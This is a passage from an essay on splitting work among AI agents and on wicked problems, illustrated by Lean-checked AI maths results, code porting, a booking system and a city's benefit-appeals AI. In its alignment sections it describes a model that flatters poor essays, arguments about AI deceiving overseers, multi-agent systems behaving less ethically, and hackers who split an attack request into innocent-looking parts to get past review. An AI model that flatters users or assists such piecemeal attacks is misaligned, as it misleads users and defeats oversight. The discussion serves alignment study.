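Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If somebody has stated a theorem in Lean, a model can split the proof into lemmas, or smaller theorems, and give each to a separate agent that doesn't need to understand the whole proof. A lemma may turn out to be useless, but nothing the other agents discover can make it false.

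Failed attempts also cost little. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presents results that an early version of its Astra model found. OpenAI estimated that finding all the solutions would cost a customer about $2,000. The model then wrote a Lean version of every argument.

The collection that OpenAI released on 6 October was much larger and less uniform. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduces new results by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, so somebody has to read the proofs of the rest. In February,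 when OpenAI tried ten research problems that mathematicians had set, it observed in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts in its October collection a day after releasing it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. These 17 make up 2.4% of the collection, but the share with errors could be much higher, because hardly anyone had had time to read the papers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland,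 a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without a Lean check.

Reading the manuscripts takes time and specialised knowledge. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, examined 30 from his field. He thought only seven were relevant and found one with a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

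A computer can also check a proof of the wrong theorem. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes a definition that counts 1 as a prime. Lean could then accept a proof that relies on sums such as 8 = 1 + 7, and the intended theorem would remain unproved. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found a milder mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Someone who reads the paper is therefore not reading the argument that the computer checked. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

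Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of these proofs came from a single prompt to a single agent, so OpenAI did not need to divide the work to produce them. Division was useful afterwards for checking, because Lean breaks an argument that few people can follow into steps that can be checked without judgement. An overseer could therefore want divisible tasks even if one agent could do all the work.

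### A port with the old program to hand

Porting a program means rewriting it in another language so that it still does the same job. In July 2026, for example, Jarred Sumner published an account of porting Bun, his program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. In a port, the old program serves as an unusually complete statement of the task. If an agent doesn't know what the new program should do when a file name contains an emoji, it can run the old one and see.

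Several agents can port different files at the same time, but the files may share data. In Zig, the programmer must release each block of memory when the program no longer needs it. Rust normally requires the code to show which part of the program owns the block. Suppose one agent ports the code that reads a web page, another ports the code that displays it, and both parts use the same block. If each agent assumes its own part owns the block, the two parts won't fit together, and one agent will have to redo some work. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a form a machine can run, will usually reject the combination before anybody uses it, whereas the architect who enlarged his windows had no such warning about the furnace.

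A test suite covers only what earlier developers thought to check, and METR's comparison of tests with maintainers' decisions showed how much it can miss. In a port, developers can also send the same million requests to the old and new programs and compare the replies, but each difference needs an explanation. The old program may give a wrong reply that thousands of customers have built software around. The developers would like to correct it, while the customers want it left alone, so somebody has to decide whether "the same job" includes the mistake.

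That decision is a small wicked problem inside a mostly tame one. The developers can finish nearly all of the port without settling it, and can keep the old program running until they do.

### A client who finds out by using it

A dental practice asks for a booking system, and the receptionist explains that it should show free appointments and let patients choose one. Separate agents build the calendar, the reminders and the payment page. After a week, the receptionist complains that patients keep taking the 11 o'clock appointment. She had always left it empty for emergencies but had never thought of this as a rule. The calendar now needs appointments that only staff can see, and the reminders have to ignore these when they are empty, but the payment page can stay as it is.

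In the experiments with growing specifications, the researchers wrote every later requirement in advance. Nobody could have done that here, because the receptionist discovered the requirement by watching the system break it. She can still recognise a version that suits her, and coding agents may help with this, since a practice that can try five versions in a week has less need to describe the right one first.

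The task becomes more wicked when the people using the system want different things. The owner of the practice may want full days, while the dentists want breaks and the patients want evening appointments. Developers may be tempted to settle the conflict with usage figures. Pérez-Ortiz describes the result on social media, where companies treat clicks and viewing time as signs of what people want. She cites an audit of Twitter, now X, which found that ranking posts by engagement amplified emotional and hostile ones, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. The company could apply this test automatically to millions of posts, but its users had never agreed to be judged by their clicks.

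### Research projects and messy tasks

A researcher usually starts with a question, but her early results may lead her to a better one. Suppose she asks whether a new fertiliser increases wheat yields. In the first season it helps on wet fields but not on dry ones, so she starts to ask how it interacts with water. Her measurements are still sound, but if an assistant has spent a month writing a chapter on average yields for her thesis, she no longer needs that chapter, even though it is correct.

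Choosing a good question is part of the work, and a proof checker does not help with it. Some mathematicians doubt that anybody at OpenAI had thought of certain questions in the October release, which were very specific or contradicted what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American* on this point. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, other researchers cannot tell which problems the model still cannot solve.

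Experts can judge research without a mechanical test, as reviewers did when they rejected the two papers written by Kirgis and colleagues' agents. Their judgments are less reliable when the work is nearly good enough. A research project is therefore ill-structured, but the people who judge it mostly want the same thing from it, and a failed experiment rarely harms anyone outside the laboratory.

METR has measured messiness, a property related to wickedness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) lists 16 features that make real work messier than a typical test problem and counts how many each task had. The features include mistakes that an agent cannot undo, surroundings that change while it works, and the lack of a supplied way to check the answer. METR's longer test tasks averaged 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than eight. METR estimated that writing a good research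 paper would have between nine and 15.

METR found that AI agents succeeded less often on messier tasks, even after accounting for how long the tasks took people. But newer models improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, so messiness did not mark a fixed limit on what models could do. The test tasks were all cleaner than writing a research paper, so the same trend may not hold for research.

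Several of the 16 features resemble properties on Rittel and Webber's list. Irreversible mistakes are similar to the problem in their freeway example, and the missing check is similar to their claim that no test is final. None of the features measures whether people disagree about what counts as success, so a very messy task can have a single client who is easy to please, such as a sailor who wants his boat repaired in a storm.

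### Failures that somebody has already named

Researchers can work on many alignment failures one at a time. Suppose a model praises users' essays regardless of quality. A researcher gives it 50 poor essays, and it praises 40 of them. After further training, it praises five of another 50. A colleague can check this progress without a theory of human values.

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported work that mitigated ten specified failures. Specifying a failure settles much of the problem before the repair begins. For the essays, somebody decided that the praise is a fault, although some users may enjoy it, and chose a way to count it. An agent that receives the essays and the count has a nearly tame problem. Predicting which failures the next model will have would be much harder, because the agent could not rely on counts of failures that people have already identified.

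The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates experimental from conceptual alignment research in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He thinks people can evaluate experiments on existing models much as they evaluate other experimental science. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because an argument about how a future system might deceive its overseers, for example, usually comes without a proof or a decisive experiment, and experts already disagree about many such arguments. Carlsmith hopes AI systems can speed up the experimental work first, and that the results might then help people evaluate the conceptual work.

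An argument can be hard to evaluate without being wicked. Two researchers who disagree about whether a system will deceive people may both want to prevent deception, and a later experiment could settle their disagreement. Until then, an overseer who divides the argument among several checkers still can't tell who is right.

### Whether alignment itself is wicked

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment is a problem nobody can finish, which would make it harder to divide into parts. His reasons resemble Rittel and Webber's, although he does not call alignment wicked. People's values conflict and change, and AI systems may help change them. If people get used to letting AI systems act for them, behaviour they would once have called overstepping may come to seem normal. A researcher who measured alignment by current attitudes might then record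 an improvement in a system that had not changed.

Judging a system by its consequences is no easier, because the consequences have no natural end date. Großmann imagines an AI system inventing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Given what people knew then, its action might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers later did severe harm, anyone who judged only by results would have to call the same action misaligned. He concludes that researchers should set the target beforehand, which again raises the question of whose target it should be.

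Großmann argues that even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it wherever people use it. He cites proofs that no procedure can decide this for every possible system and input. These proofs don't rule out guarantees for particular systems. Similarly, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but programmers often prove that a particular program will. Großmann grants that the proofs concern the worst case and that developers can meet narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions.

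His point about rare failures is more practical. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it 50 million times a day, it fails about 50 times a day.

Großmann's most important argument about decomposition is that alignment "does not compose", meaning that well-behaved parts can form a badly behaved whole. He describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models that had all learned to follow the same ethical principles. Organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann notes that neither this study nor similar ones show that the agents were perfectly aligned before they began to interact.

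He gives another example in which each part is a single answer. A small group of hackers wants to break into a computer system but doesn't know its software. The group asks an AI system to explain how the software is organised, then to interpret some logs, and then to adapt existing code. Each answer may be acceptable alone, so a reviewer who sees one at a time could approve all three, even though together they make the attack possible.

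Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*. Their ten problems range from the technical limits of AI systems to what it will mean to be human when those systems are everywhere. They claim that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of these problems are not wicked. They propose separating questions of fact from questions of value, and argue that a mainly factual problem should have a near-optimal solution once people agree on how to score the possible outcomes. Researchers can also test whether a new method overcomes a technical limitation.

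But Leech and colleagues count aligning AI with human goals among the "better candidates" for a wicked problem. They write that it has no stopping rule and that people judge a solution by how well it fits their values. Their example comes from AI governance. Someone who prefers democracy would see a technology that gives informed voters more control over their government as progress, while a supporter of dictatorship would hope for very different inventions.

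Großmann therefore disagrees with Leech and colleagues less than the titles of their works suggest. Both accept that researchers can solve narrow, precise problems and that people's values differ. Leech and colleagues want to keep open the possibility that some of the ten problems will be solved, or at least closer to a solution, by 2050. Großmann fears that people who wait for a solution to alignment will put off measures they already need.

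Großmann has the better argument on the narrow question of wickedness. Leech and colleagues make a problem tame by assuming that people have agreed on how to score the outcomes, but in a wicked problem they haven't. A precise version of the problem can still be worth solving, but it does not show that the original was tame, because whoever made it precise had to choose between values that other people still dispute.

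People might find it easier to agree on how to choose than on the choice itself. Großmann discusses a proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, and objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. Moving the problem can still be a large improvement. Voters who cannot agree on a tax rate still accept elections that their party loses, and they can argue for a different rate before the next one.

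### Writing down the risks of one system

Stuhlmüller gave "What are the risks of deploying this AI system?" as an example of the questions people will eventually want machine learning to help answer. The answer can change even if the system does not. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company adjust how a protein binds to another molecule. This may be harmless until a new pathogen appears that depends on a similar bond. The same help could then be useful to someone who wants to do harm.

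A risk can also appear because of how people use a system. Suppose that a city wants to offer its residents an AI system that helps them to appeal when the council refuses them housing benefit. An official divides the question of risk into five parts and gives each to a different team:

1. How often does the system misstate the rules?
2. Does it reveal personal data?
3. Does it help people to make false claims?
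4. Does it work for residents who speak little English?
5. What happens if it breaks down?

When the city tries the system in one district, the system misstates the rules in 2% of its answers and reveals no personal data in 10,000 attempts to extract some. The third team submits 20 false appeals that the system helped to write, and the council's staff catch 19. The system works almost as well in six other languages as in English, and residents can use paper forms when it breaks down. The official is ready to report that the risks are small.

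Then somebody notices that appeals in the district have risen to two and a half times their usual number. The council normally receives 400 appeals a month across the city, and its staff can decide 500. If appeals rose as much across the whole city, 1,000 would arrive each month and the backlog would grow by 500 a month. After six months, 3,000 people would be waiting, and deciding their cases would take another six months.

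No team had looked for this, because the system was meant to help people appeal. Großmann describes the same danger more generally, noting that many institutions can cope only because submitting things to them takes time and effort, much of which AI removes. The official had treated inaccurate help as a risk, but accurate help is now a risk too, because improving the system could make the queue longer.

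The teams' work does not all become useless. Some of it remains valid, and some needs another look.

| Part | First finding | After the rise in appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Errors about the rules | 2% of answers | Valid, though more users will now receive a wrong answer |
| Personal data | No leaks in 10,000 attempts | Valid as long as the software and its data stay the same |
| False claims | Staff caught 19 of 20 | Needs repeating, since hurried staff may catch fewer |
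| Other languages | Almost as good as English | Valid, but now also a possible cause of the longer queue |
| Breakdowns | Residents can use paper forms | Needs repeating, since staff may be unable to handle so many forms |

None of the teams can determine whether the rise in appeals is harmful. Suppose 40% of the 600 extra appeals deserve to succeed. Each month, 240 more people would then claim money the council owed them. Meanwhile, the 400 people who would have appealed anyway might wait six months instead of a few weeks, and some could lose their homes. The finance director may list the 240 payments as a cost, while a tenants' group may see them as the best reason to have the system.

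More research would help with some of this. An analyst could estimate how many tenants are likely to be evicted while they wait, and both sides might then agree to hire more staff. But the estimate would not settle how many evictions are too many for the sake of 240 successful claims. Somebody has to make that judgement on the city's behalf, and residents who lose by it may reasonably object.

The list of risks also depends on what the city would do about them. If it hired enough staff to decide 1,000 appeals a month, the queue would disappear and the main question would be who should pay. If it limited the system to the poorest residents, the queue would be shorter, but the system would need to check people's incomes. The second team would then have to search for leaks again, because the system would hold new data. The city might also buy another AI system to decide the appeals, and the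 official would need to find out how often that system was wrong and whether people would accept its refusals. She cannot complete her list of risks until she knows which remedies the city is considering, just as Rittel's man in the locked room could not ask about the ceiling until he had chosen the machines.

The official could ask a more precise question, such as how many people would be waiting after six months if the council hired nobody and the whole city behaved like the trial district. An analyst can answer that, and the council can later compare the forecast with the actual queue. Leech and colleagues have this kind of question in mind, and the finance director and the tenants' group could both use the answer. The official would also have to say what the forecast leaves out. Otherwise, the councillors may believe that most of the problem is under control, as Churchman feared managers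 would.

The trial is a sensible precaution, because mistakes in one district are easier to correct than mistakes across a city. If the queue grows too long, the council can switch the system off and work through the remaining appeals, but a tenant who lost her flat while she waited will not get it back.
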